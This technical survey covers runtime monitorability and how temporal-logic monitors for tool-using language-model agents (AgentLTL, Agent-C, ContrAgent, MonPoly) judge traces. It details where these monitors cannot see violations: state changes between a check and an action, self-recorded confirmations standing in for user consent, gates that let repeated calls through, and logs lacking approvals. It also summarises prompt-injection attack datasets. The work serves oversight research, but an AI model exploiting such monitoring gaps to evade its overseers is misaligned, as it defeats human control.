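| check-private, four other events, upload | 0.033 |
| check-private, upload, check-private | 0.002 |
| check-private, upload, four other events, check-private | 0.007 |
| check-private, upload, check-public | 0.45 |
| check-public, upload, check-public | 0.997 |

Small probabilities add up over a run. If the agent makes 20 uploads and complies perfectly with property C (every upload comes straight after a check that found the bucket private), the chance of at least one violation is still 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the step after each upload is again check-private, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00204)²⁰, or about 4%. We can multiply the probabilities because an accurate check reveals the state, and in this model nothing before the check then affects what comes after it.

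The later checks do not make the agent safer. The forecast before the run is 18% whether or not the agent checks again after each upload. The estimate falls to 4% only in the roughly 70% of runs where all 20 later checks find the bucket private. In the other runs, at least one check finds the bucket public and the estimate is much higher.

In the model, a private bucket has a 1% chance of becoming public at each step, so property A (the bucket is never public) fails with probability 1 on an endless run. The monitor could report this before the first event, so it makes more sense to ask for the probability that A has failed so far, or that it will fail within the next hundred steps.

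### Monitorability with a small error

In 2011, Prasad Sistla, Miloš Žefran and Yao Feng defined monitorability for systems of this kind. Their monitor observes only the system's outputs and may make mistakes. Its acceptance accuracy is the probability that it accepts a run that satisfies the property, and its rejection accuracy is the probability that it rejects a run that violates the property. The University of Illinois Chicago's project page, *CPS Project (NSF)*, relates acceptance accuracy to false alarms and rejection accuracy to missed alarms. A system is monitorable for a property if monitors can bring both accuracies as close to 1 as desired, and strongly monitorable if a single monitor has both equal to 1.

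This allows for properties that no monitor can decide with certainty. For example, a mistake in the permissions may have given a second team access to the bucket from the start. Checks would then find it public 10% of the time instead of 5%. Any finite series of check results is possible with or without the mistake, so a sound monitor outputs ? forever. But after enough checks, the share of public results shows whether the mistake was made, with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

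Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, show how fast the error shrinks as a monitor reads more outputs. They split the system into two models, one for correct runs and one for faulty runs, and compare how likely each is to produce the observed outputs. If the monitor reads N blocks of outputs of a fixed length and picks the likelier model, each kind of error has a probability of at most 2 · exp(−c²N/18), where c is a positive number that depends on how much the two models differ. A second monitor keeps reading until the evidence for a fault is strong enough. It detects every fault with probability 1 and keeps the probability of a false alarm below any chosen limit. Kiefer and Sistla also prove that monitorability is decidable in polynomial time, which corrects the 2011 paper's claim that it is undecidable. Strong monitorability is harder to decide (PSPACE-complete).

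More observations help only if they keep supplying evidence. Kiefer and Sistla give an example of two models that both output a for a while and then b forever, differing only in how soon they tend to switch. Each run has one switch, so the monitor gets no more evidence after it and has to guess. A single upload to the bucket is similar. Once a check has followed the upload, the probability of a violation stays at, say, 0.002 or 0.45 however long the agent continues. So B isn't monitorable for an agent that uploads one file, even in this more lenient sense.

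A different probabilistic method helps with rules that are undecided only because the future is open, such as the citation rule G(search → F cite). Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, assumes that the system is an unknown finite Markov chain whose states the monitor can see, and that every transition has at least some known minimum probability. The monitor assumes the chain has only the states and transitions seen so far. The run then satisfies the property with probability either 0 or 1, which gives the verdict. The monitor also reports a confidence, based on how much better this chain explains the trace than any chain with the opposite verdict. With probability 1, the verdict is correct from some point on and the confidence then grows without limit. Fischer doesn't give a probability that the property holds, because this would require a prior distribution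 over possible systems, and engineers design systems rather than draw them at random. The method doesn't work for B, because the monitor can't see the bucket's state.

### A probabilistic verifier for agents

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies probabilities to tool-using agents. Its monitor intercepts each tool call and blocks it if the chance of a policy violation is above a threshold. The uncertain facts are mainly whether a file contains sensitive data, as judged by a classifier, and whether a redaction tool has failed. Each fact has a lower and an upper probability, and the monitor doesn't assume that the facts are independent.

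In their example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and sends it to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks data if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and redaction fails. If these facts were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 27.2%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when a is sensitive and b isn't, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. The difference can be much larger if the same redaction tool runs twice on a file. The second run may miss exactly what the first one missed, but assuming independence would square the failure probability.

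Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, which turns the task into an optimisation problem (a semidefinite program) of polynomial size. They prove that the solution to this problem is never below the exact worst case. So if the input probabilities are right, any action the monitor allows has a violation probability no higher than the threshold.

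They tested this on recorded agent runs, 197 from the Intercode benchmark and 377 from ATBench, leaving out runs too complex for the exact calculation. The Intercode results below are for a threshold of 20%. An action counts as unsafe if its exact worst-case probability is above that threshold.

| Method | Share of blocked actions that were unsafe | Share of unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
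| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline, an earlier solver that also allows for dependence | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Random sampling that assumes independence | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Rounding each probability to yes or no first | 0.986 | 0.716 |

The new method took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode, compared with 1.0 for Praline, and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, compared with 7.2. It was slower than Praline on a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software (1.9 seconds against 0.3). The perfect scores show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but they don't measure how often data really leaked, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random.

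The model also has no hidden changes, because only the agent's own calls alter its state. To cover the bucket, an engineer would have to add an uncertain fact for each upload, such as "the bucket was public at this step". If each fact has a probability of 0.01 and independence is not assumed, the bound for 20 uploads is 20%, close to the earlier 18%. For 100 uploads it is 100%, whereas the Markov model gives 63%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say their main limitation is that the bound can drift towards 1 on long runs, even if every risk is small.

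### Probabilistic trace expressions

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) uses probabilities to fill gaps in a log. A trace expression describes which sequences of events a protocol allows, and it can express patterns that no finite automaton can, such as matching every "push" with a later "pop". The probabilistic version also gives the probability of each allowed event at each point. Each gap must stand for exactly one event, and the only uncertainty is which event that was.

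In one example, the first event is missing and was either message 1 (probability 0.7) or message 4 (0.3). The monitor then observes message 2, which the protocol allows only after message 1 and which follows it with probability 0.6. Ancona and colleagues define two ways to update the 0.7. One counts only the uncertainty from gaps and leaves the value at 0.7. The other also counts how likely the observed event was and gives 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42. Neither value rises to 1, because the first event may still have been message 4, which would make message 2 a breach of the protocol. The model doesn't include how often agents break the protocol, so the remaining 0.3 isn't the probability of a breach.

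Ancona and colleagues prove that the second calculation matches the forward algorithm when the protocol comes from a hidden Markov model. They do not prove a limit on the error of a verdict. Their implementation is a proof of concept with no experimental results, and they warn that the number of possible states can grow quickly with each gap.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

All these numbers depend on the model. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, shows that probabilities make no additional properties monitorable unless some Markov chains are ruled out as models. The paper calls a monitor probabilistically sound if, for every Markov chain, its probability of accepting is at most the probability that the property holds, and its probability of rejecting is at most the probability that the property fails. This is equivalent to ordinary soundness,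 because if a monitor wrongly accepts even one trace, some chain produces that trace with probability 1. The same equivalence holds for completeness.

The probabilities usually come from past data. Stoller and colleagues learn their model from complete traces, so the bucket's owner would need a period in which somebody recorded every change. Suppose the record covers 1,000 steps that each began with the bucket private, and the bucket was opened in 10 of them. The estimated probability of an opening is 0.01 per step, but a standard 95% upper limit is about 0.017, which raises the forecast for 20 uploads from 18% to 29%.

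More data reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help if behaviour changes. The agent may start to work at busier hours, or a new colleague may join. The timing of uploads can also be related to the hidden state. Suppose colleagues tend to open the bucket just before they ask the agent for an upload, which makes an upload five times as likely when the bucket is public. The 0.01 then becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 0.048, even though outsiders change the bucket at the same rates as before and the log looks normal. Solko-Breslin and colleagues face the same problem with attackers, who might choose inputs that make a classifier fail. They assume that attackers can't affect the failure rates and leave it to others to test this assumption.

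One reply is to use ranges instead of exact probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that estimates from learned hidden Markov models aren't conservative, and it leaves the choices of other actors open instead of giving them fixed probabilities. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn an interval for each transition probability, which is wide where data is scarce. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals gives for the trace, which is computable in polynomial time. If the true model lies within the intervals, the monitor never underestimates the true risk.

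In a test with two simulated robots that must not collide, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. But the guarantee depends on the model having the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables in a simulated board game, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk on some traces. On the largest models that finished within the time limit, every method they tried gave estimates far from the true values.

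For the bucket, the owner might know only that the chance of an opening is between 0.005 and 0.05 per step and the chance of a closing is between 0.1 and 0.5. Over 20 uploads, each straight after a successful check, the chance of a violation is then between 10% and 64%. If a private result also follows each upload, it is between 1% and 42%. The 64% and 42% limits hold even if the rates vary from step to step within their ranges, so intervals remain useful when behaviour changes moderately. They are much less useful against someone who reacts to the agent, for example with a script that opens the bucket right after every check and closes it after the upload. An owner who can't rule this out has to raise the upper limits of both rates to 1. The probability of a violation can then be anything from 0 to 1, which is no more informative than the verdict ?.

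## What can be monitored in place of a property that cannot be?

An engineer without a usable assumption or usable probabilities can still change the property. The monitor then gives verdicts again, but they apply to the new property, and someone has to work out what they imply about the original.

The right substitute depends on what blocks the verdict. The citation rule G(search → F cite) never gets a verdict because any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy or violate it. Deadlines, approximations and graded verdicts all address that problem. They don't help with property B (no upload goes into a public bucket), which can't be monitored because the trace doesn't contain pub, so B needs a substitute that mentions only recorded events.

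### Adding a deadline

A citation can always come later, so no finite trace violates the citation rule. A deadline of k steps removes this possibility. For k = 3, the rule becomes

G(search → (X cite ∨ XX cite ∨ XXX cite))

The monitor only has to count how long the oldest unanswered search has been waiting. One citation answers every earlier search, and a new search doesn't extend the deadline of an old one. This takes five states: nothing pending, a wait of 0, 1 or 2 steps, and violated. In general, a deadline of k steps takes k + 2 states.

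| Step | Event | Wait of the oldest unanswered search | Verdict with the deadline | Verdict without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | 0 | ? | ? |
| 2 | other | 1 | ? | ? |
| 3 | search | 2 | ? | ? |
| 4 | cite | none pending | ? | ? |
| 5 | search | 0 | ? | ? |
| 6 | other | 1 | ? | ? |
| 7 | other | 2 | ? | ? |
| 8 | other | 3 | false | ? |
| 9 | cite | none pending | false | ? |

The new rule is a safety property, and its monitor detects every violation exactly three steps after the search. However, "false" now means that a citation was late, not that it never came. If the run ends after step 9, the original rule holds under LTLf, although the deadline monitor has already output a permanent "false".

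The monitor's output does not by itself show whether the original rule is violated. The new rule is stronger, since any run that meets every deadline also satisfies the original. On an open run its monitor can only output "false", and violating a stronger rule does not imply violating a weaker one. A missed deadline does imply a violation of the original rule if every response that comes at all comes within k steps, because then no response will ever come. This condition fails in Bollig's system 4, where r eventually follows every error but can take arbitrarily long. For any k, some run of that system misses the deadline and still satisfies the original rule. A larger k makes such false alarms rarer but delays the correct ones.

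Adding a deadline to a property doesn't stop it from depending on hidden state. For example, a rule that the bucket must be private again within three steps still depends on the value of pub at steps where the trace doesn't show it.

### Keeping the verdicts that exist

Some properties that aren't classically monitorable still have good or bad prefixes, so throwing them out loses real verdicts. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, show that two monitorable properties together preserve all of them. For any property P,

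- the best safety approximation contains every infinite sequence that has no bad prefix for P, and is the smallest safety property that contains P;
- the best co-safety approximation contains every infinite sequence that has a good prefix for P, and is the largest co-safety property contained in P.

Every property has a smallest safety property containing it, because any intersection of safety properties is itself a safety property. A sequence outside the intersection violates at least one of these properties, so it has a bad prefix for that property. The same prefix is bad for the intersection, because every sequence in the intersection also belongs to that property.

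The monitor for the safety approximation outputs "false" on exactly the same prefixes as the monitor for P. If u is a bad prefix for P, the approximation excludes every continuation of u, because each one begins with u. Conversely, the approximation contains P, so any prefix that is bad for the approximation is also bad for P. By a symmetric argument, the monitor for the co-safety approximation outputs "true" on exactly the same prefixes as the monitor for P.

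An example of theirs, with its events renamed for the bucket, is

(open ∧ F close) ∨ (close ∧ GF check-private)

The formula requires that the agent either opens the bucket first and closes it later, or closes the bucket first and later checks find it private infinitely often. The best safety approximation is open ∨ close, because any other first event violates the formula and no later event can. The best co-safety approximation is open ∧ F close.

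| Trace so far | open ∨ close | open ∧ F close | What follows for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload | false | false | false |
| open | true | ? | undecided, but "false" is no longer possible |
| open, upload, close | true | true | true |
| close | true | false | no verdict will ever come |

(The corresponding table in the paper has ? for the second "false" in the first row. This is a slip, because a prefix that rules out the original also rules out everything contained in it.)

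After close, a verdict of "true" on the safety approximation means only that no finite trace can prove a violation. The original property would still be violated if the checks stopped.

The approximations require almost no extra work, because the standard monitor construction already builds a finite automaton for each, one from the formula and one from its negation. But they can be uninformative. For GF check-private, the safety approximation allows every sequence and the co-safety approximation allows none, so both verdicts are known before the first event. B is already a safety property, so its best safety approximation is B itself, and a monitor for it still needs pub.

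### Stopping when no verdict can come

Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, had already proposed a practical version. Their tool builds the ordinary monitor, finds states with output ? that cannot lead to a state with output true or false, and relabels them "give up". In the example above, the monitor gives up and frees its resources after close, but keeps running after open.

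The extended version, *Towards partial monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), also lists the events that can still change the verdict in each state. After an open event, only a close event can change it, so the system can stop sending the monitor anything else. This cut the data sent to the monitor by more than half in tests on randomly generated safety and co-safety formulas and random traces.

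Ferrando and Cardoso give the example of a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. While radiation is low, the verdict remains open. If radiation becomes high, the rover must eventually go for decontamination, and the monitor waits for this. If it becomes medium, the rover must keep inspecting tanks forever, and the monitor stops without a verdict. If the only rule is "inspect tank 1 infinitely often", the monitor stops before the first event. They recommend rewriting a rule that simple into a monitorable one, even if it becomes less general.

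"Give up" means that the monitor can no longer reach a verdict, though the property may still hold or fail. The test for giving up assumes that the monitor sees every proposition. The ordinary monitor for B has a reachable state with output "false", so this test would keep it running forever, even though no trace of the bucket can supply the evidence for that output. A belief-set monitor would give up on B at the start.

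### Graded verdicts

Robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, grades how badly a run violates a formula. It keeps the syntax of LTL but replaces the single truth value with four. For G s, these are the values of G s (s always holds), FG s (s holds permanently from some point on), GF s (s holds infinitely often) and F s (s holds at least once). *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) constructs monitors that output true, false or ? for each of the four. In its example, s means that a drone is flying stably.

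| Steps so far | G s | FG s | GF s | F s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| all stable | ? | ? | ? | true |
| all unstable | false | ? | ? | ? |
| some stable, some unstable | false | ? | ? | true |

After a shaky take-off, an ordinary monitor for G s outputs "false" from then on. The robust monitor also reports, in the last column, that the drone has since been stable at least once. The two middle values remain undetermined because no finite prefix decides either formula.

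Robust LTL's grading also changes the meaning of rules with an assumption, such as "if a always holds, then g always holds". In ordinary LTL, a single step where a fails satisfies the rule, however often g fails. In robust LTL, if a fails only finitely often, the rule still limits g to finitely many failures.

Mascle and colleagues tested robust LTL on the 97 formulas of Bauer and colleagues. All of them were monitorable, including the 43 (44.3%) that are not monitorable in LTL. However, "monitorable" means something different in robust LTL. It requires only that every prefix can be extended to a point where at least one of the four values is settled.

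For GF s, the four formulas are GF s, FGF s, GFF s and FF s. The first three are all equivalent to GF s and never get a verdict. The last is equivalent to F s, so the robust monitor can report that s has happened at least once, as an ordinary monitor for F s could, but not whether s keeps happening.

The result is even worse for the citation rule, whose most lenient version, F(search → F cite), becomes true at the first event that isn't a search. After the trace "search, other", the monitor's last value is "true", although the agent has cited nothing. B would pass the test for the same reason, even with pub hidden, because any event other than an upload makes its most lenient version true.

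The first of the four values is the ordinary LTL value, once every implication φ → ψ is written as ¬φ ∨ ψ. For the 43 formulas that LTL couldn't monitor, this value stays ? on every trace. So the experiment shows that a weaker question about each formula can be answered, but the original question is as undecidable as before. The result also depends on how a rule is phrased. GF s is monitorable in robust LTL but its negation isn't, whereas in LTL a formula and its negation are either both monitorable or both unmonitorable.

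The gain is more convincing for formulas that were already monitorable. For 33 of these 54 formulas, the robust monitor has more distinct outputs than the ordinary one, typically because it can report a partial recovery after a violation.

### Rules about the trace instead of the world

To replace B, an engineer needs a rule about recorded events. Property C (every upload comes straight after a check that found the bucket private) is the obvious candidate. How much the engineer can infer about B from a verdict on C depends on which executions are possible.

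Let S be the set of possible executions, φ the original property, and ψ a property of the trace. The substitute ψ is sufficient for φ if every execution in S that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ. It is necessary for φ if every execution in S that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ.

| ψ is | If ψ holds | If ψ fails |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient only | φ holds | φ may hold or fail |
| necessary only | φ may hold or fail | φ fails |
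| both | φ holds | φ fails |
| neither | φ may hold or fail | φ may hold or fail |

When outsiders may act at any time, C is neither sufficient nor necessary for B. It isn't sufficient because a colleague can open the bucket between the check and the upload, as in the second execution of the first bucket table. It isn't necessary because an agent that makes its only upload to a private bucket without checking first breaks C but not B.

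Another rule wouldn't do much better. Any trace with an upload is consistent with an execution in which that upload went into a public bucket, so a sufficient rule has to forbid all uploads. Every trace is also consistent with an execution in which all uploads went into a private bucket, so the only necessary rule is one that no trace can break. Property A (the bucket is never public) does have a useful necessary substitute, G ¬(open ∨ check-public). A sound monitor for A can report a violation exactly when the trace violates this formula.

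If only the agent can change the bucket, C becomes sufficient, because nothing can happen between the check and the upload. It still isn't necessary, so a violation of C shows only that the agent skipped a step, and an operator still has to find out whether the file went into a public bucket. While the run is open, "false" is the only verdict the monitor for C can output. At the end of the run it can output "true", which proves that every upload was safe.

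An operator can still reasonably require an agent to comply with C, but anyone reporting that the agent complied shouldn't claim that no file went into a public bucket.

### Which extra observation would make B visible?

To decide B, the log must distinguish uploads to a public bucket from uploads to a private one. A check is a separate step and reveals pub only at that step.

The next table compares what the log could contain about one upload. The last column uses the rates from the earlier example, where an outsider opens a private bucket with probability 0.01 per step and closes a public one with probability 0.2.

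| What the log contains | State at the upload, if outsiders are unrestricted | Chance that it was public, at the example rates |
|---|---|---|
| no check for a long time | unknown | 0.048 |
| private result one step before | unknown | 0.01 |
| private result one step after | unknown | 0.01 |
| private results on both sides | unknown | 0.002 |
| status returned by the upload itself | known | 0 or 1 |

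The figure for a check afterwards is 0.048 · 0.2 / (0.048 · 0.2 + 0.952 · 0.99), or about 0.01, assuming the previous check was long ago. So the two single checks are equally good evidence, but only the earlier one can stop an upload.

The rule "a private result comes straight before and straight after every upload" is sufficient for B if outsiders' changes last at least three steps, but not if outsiders are unrestricted. It isn't necessary in either case.

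The last row of the table changes the upload call instead of adding a check. Suppose the call returns the bucket's status at the moment it writes the file. The log then contains upload-private or upload-public in place of upload, which gives seven observations instead of six, and B is equivalent to

G ¬upload-public

This rule is necessary and sufficient for B, whatever outsiders do. It refers only to recorded events, so an ordinary monitor detects every violation at the step where it happens.

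The storage service itself has to read the bucket's status and write the file as one operation, so that the status is read at the moment of writing. If the tool writes the file and then sends a separate status query, the log looks the same but records the status after the write. A service that can combine the two steps could also refuse to write to a public bucket, preventing the violation rather than just reporting it.

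Even when B is fully visible, it may not cover everything the owner cares about. If a colleague opens the bucket one step after a safe upload, anyone can read the file, and B still holds. The rule G(upload → G ¬pub) excludes this case by requiring that the bucket not be public when the agent uploads something or at any later step. The status returned by the upload covers only the first step of that period, so a monitor for this rule can again miss a step between two checks when the bucket is public.

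## What can current monitors of language-model agents soundly claim?

Each upload can return the bucket's status only if the storage service cooperates, but most temporal monitors for tool-using agents have to work with the logs that agents already produce. Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL scores finished runs and can also block calls as the agent proposes them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which also reads parts of the tools' state before each call. ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks the agent's behavior separately from its environment's. Kekatos and colleagues applied an existing monitor, MonPoly, to runs that other researchers had recorded.

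| Monitor | What the trace contains | Specification language | When it judges a call | Main result | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) | tool, arguments, result, position | first-order LTL on finite traces | before execution, or after the run | blocking with a warning raised compliance for 5 of 7 models | the recorded calls and results broke none of the rules checked |
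| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | the call, its result, and selected state read just before it | its own language, translated into first-order logic | before execution | 100% compliance, against 70–93% for two unguarded commercial models on ordinary tasks | the rules held for the calls and the state readings |
| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | calls, results, messages, permissions, counters | LTLf contracts with an assumption and a guarantee | before execution, or after the run | correct handling of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% | no contract failed on the recorded events |
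| MonPoly study (Kekatos and colleagues) | calls sorted into risky actions and approvals | first-order temporal logic with time bounds | after the run | flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of benign runs | no listed type of action came without an earlier approval event |

All four monitors can decide property C (every upload comes immediately after a check that found the bucket private) or something close to it. Agent-C's language has no "next" operator, so it can't require the check to come immediately before the upload, but it can require a fresh reading of the bucket's state. None of the four can decide property B (no upload goes into a public bucket) without an assumption about who else changes the bucket.

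### What it means for a call to pass

AgentLTL, Agent-C and ContrAgent can each act as a gate that adds the proposed call to the trace so far and lets it go ahead unless the extended trace permanently violates a rule. For most rules the verdict is still inconclusive at that point, so a pass means only that the gate found no permanent violation.

The citation rule G(search → F cite) can therefore never block a search. Elkoussy and Perez score such rules only at the end of the run. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything still pending and records a failure if the agent doesn't do it. Agent-C ends the run with an error status if it can't establish that stopping is allowed, and its main theorem covers only runs that end with the "safe" status.

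The gates also differ in how they handle several rules at once. In the earlier example, an agent must cite something after every search but nothing after its report. It searches, then files the report without having cited anything. AgentLTL and ContrAgent check each rule separately, so they let the report through. ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts in advance, but it finds none here because a run without any search satisfies both rules. Agent-C passes the trace and its whole specification to a logic solver, which finds that no continuation is compliant, so Agent-C can block the report.

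Agent-C queries a solver at every call to check that a compliant continuation exists. If the solver doesn't confirm this within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call, so a rejection doesn't always prove a violation. ContrAgent instead simplifies each formula step by step. Its failure reports are sound, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can come later than the first bad prefix, which may be too late for an irreversible call.

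AgentLTL's gentler mode gives no guarantee, because it blocks a violating call with a warning but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it.

A more awkward problem is that recorded events may be weak evidence of what a rule requires. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed to their test environment. The agent calls this tool itself, and the call only adds an entry to the trace. A rule that checks for this entry can establish that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one. Kekatos and colleagues count any earlier call whose name contains a word such as "confirm" or "verify" as an approval. ContrAgent has predicates that test the user's messages directly, which provides better evidence, although matching a text pattern can still give the wrong result about what a person agreed to.

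### Rules that refer to the environment's state

Agent-C comes closest to monitoring the environment itself. Developers supply functions that read part of a tool's state without changing it, and rules can refer to the results. In one example, a customer asks for a refund to a payment account other than the one used for the order. The trace may not contain the original payment method, so a rule that refers only to calls may not be enough to determine whether the refund is allowed. Agent-C looks up the method in the order record and blocks the call.

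The same mechanism could enforce B by allowing an upload only if a reading of the bucket's status returns "private". This is sound if, as Kamath and colleagues assume, no other process modifies the tools' state. The bucket then can't change between the reading and the upload, so every upload the mechanism allows goes into a private bucket.

The guarantee no longer holds if a colleague can also change the bucket. Agent-C reads the bucket's status, queries the solver, and then lets the call run, so the colleague could make the bucket public after the reading but before the upload. The log entry would still show an upload with the status "private", just like an entry from a service that reads the status while writing the file. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to know how the system took the reading.

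The experiments couldn't expose this problem. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The simulated customer only writes messages, and only the agent's tools change the database, so the assumption always held.

ContrAgent's contracts contain explicit assumptions about the environment, but ContrAgent doesn't use them to infer unobserved state, as a monitor does with the environment assumptions of Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta. It evaluates the assumption and the guarantee separately, both on recorded events. If the bucket is public only during an upload and every check finds it private, the assumption "checks always find the bucket private" therefore appears to hold. If an assumption fails permanently, the agent is no longer responsible under the contract, which helps assign blame, for instance when a policy service returned no valid authorisation.

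Enforcing such an assumption also carries a risk. ContrAgent can withhold a tool result from the agent if the result violates an assumption. In the bucket example, it could withhold the result "public", which the agent needs in order to stop uploading. Withholding a result also does not undo what the tool has already done, as Xiao and colleagues note.

In addition to its rules about calls, AgentLTL requires every file path, identifier or number in the final answer to have appeared in some tool result. This catches answers that a model gives from memory, but it can't detect when a tool result is out of date. The agent from the web-shop example could satisfy this rule by repeating the outdated free-shipping threshold it had read.

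Even when files don't change, the rule doesn't test whether an answer is correct. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where functions and classes were defined in 16 code repositories. With the default prompt, 51.8% of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, satisfied the rule, but only 3.4% both satisfied it and were correct. Refusals inflate the 51.8% because a refusal that names nothing automatically satisfies the rule. About half of the answers from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were correct, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule.

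### When the log contains no approvals or times

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The first is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

which means that every destructive action a has an approval for a somewhere before it. They tested the rules on three collections. AgentDojo contains runs in which planted instructions try to divert the agent from its task. STAC contains chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

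| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 71 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 44 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo runs come from GPT-4o, an old model, so these figures describe the logged runs, not how agents behave now. On STAC, three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same number of chains as MonPoly. That is good evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules are the right ones.

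The rules are written in temporal logic, but their verdicts on these logs hardly depend on past events. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval event, so "O approved(a)" is false at every step. The rule above therefore reduces to G ∀a ¬destructive(a), which flags any destructive action. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flag 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because users often ask the agent to pay someone and the logs record no approval.

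The collections record the order of calls but not their times, so monitors also cannot check them against time bounds, such as a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old. Kekatos and colleagues therefore counted an approval no matter how old it was. To demonstrate time bounds, they wrote their own logs, in which the same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails after 48. These logs show that the language can express such rules, but not how often agents break them.

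Their audit of the three collections shows how little there is for a temporal rule to use.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| real time stamps | none | none | none |
| structured state | none | none | none |
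| whether an action is reversible | none | none | none |

Better logging alone wouldn't supply the approvals. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent later proposes. In STAC the user speaks again, but a search of the messages found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. The same search found permission before a database change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, where the policy tells the agent to ask first. The shortage is thus a feature of collections built to study attacks, and agent logs can contain approvals when someone is there to give them.

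Kekatos and colleagues then used AgentDojo's banking tasks to measure what each kind of information adds. Each level in the next table includes the levels above it.

| The log provides | Rule it allows | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| action type | no transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| recipient | no transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
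| trustworthy provenance | the same, with the source of the payee's details verified | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| approval identifier | approval for this particular transfer | can't be tested | can't be tested |
| time and state | time limits and conditions on state | can't be tested | can't be tested |

The recipient makes a difference because the rule now depends on what happened earlier in the run. The benign figures come from only 25 runs, but in a larger sample of 700 benign banking runs from many models, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Recorded provenance can be manipulated, so a monitor that relies on it needs a way to verify its source. The last two levels had no data to use because 1,545 runs contained no approvals or time stamps.

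The trace format that Kekatos and colleagues propose would fill these gaps. Its twelve fields record each event's time, session, actor, tool, action type, object, recipient, source, approval identifier and trust domain, and the state before and after the event. They argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the software that runs the agent has all of them when it calls a tool. This is plausible for the session or the tool's name, but doubtful for the two state fields, at least outside a simulation. The software doesn't hold the state of a remote bucket locally, so it would have to query the bucket twice for each call, and it can't get the later state until the call has finished.

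Even a complete record in this format wouldn't always be enough to decide B. The two state readings are closer together than checks before and after the upload would be, but a colleague could still open and close the bucket between them.

### Comparing verdicts with the actual state

To measure how often a trace-based verdict is wrong about the world, an experimenter needs a second record that the monitor can't read. For B, that record must contain the true value of pub at every upload, not just at the end, because a bucket that was public during an upload may be private again by then. The experiment must also include some changes to pub that produce no event in the agent's trace. The experimenter can then count how often a verdict of "true" or "false" was wrong, and how many violations ended with an inconclusive verdict.

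Two recent benchmarks provide part of this. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the environment's state and a log of every change separately from what the agent sees. In twelve of its tasks, the first call of an important operation, such as a refund, returns only a message that the result isn't confirmed yet. The operation has gone through in one version of the task but not in the other. The same calls produce identical observations in both versions up to and including that message.

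This is a pair of executions deliberately built to be indistinguishable, so a sound monitor has to leave "the refund exists" undecided when the message arrives. But a refund persists, unlike the state of a bucket at a past upload, so the agent can look it up and a later event in the trace can settle whether it exists.

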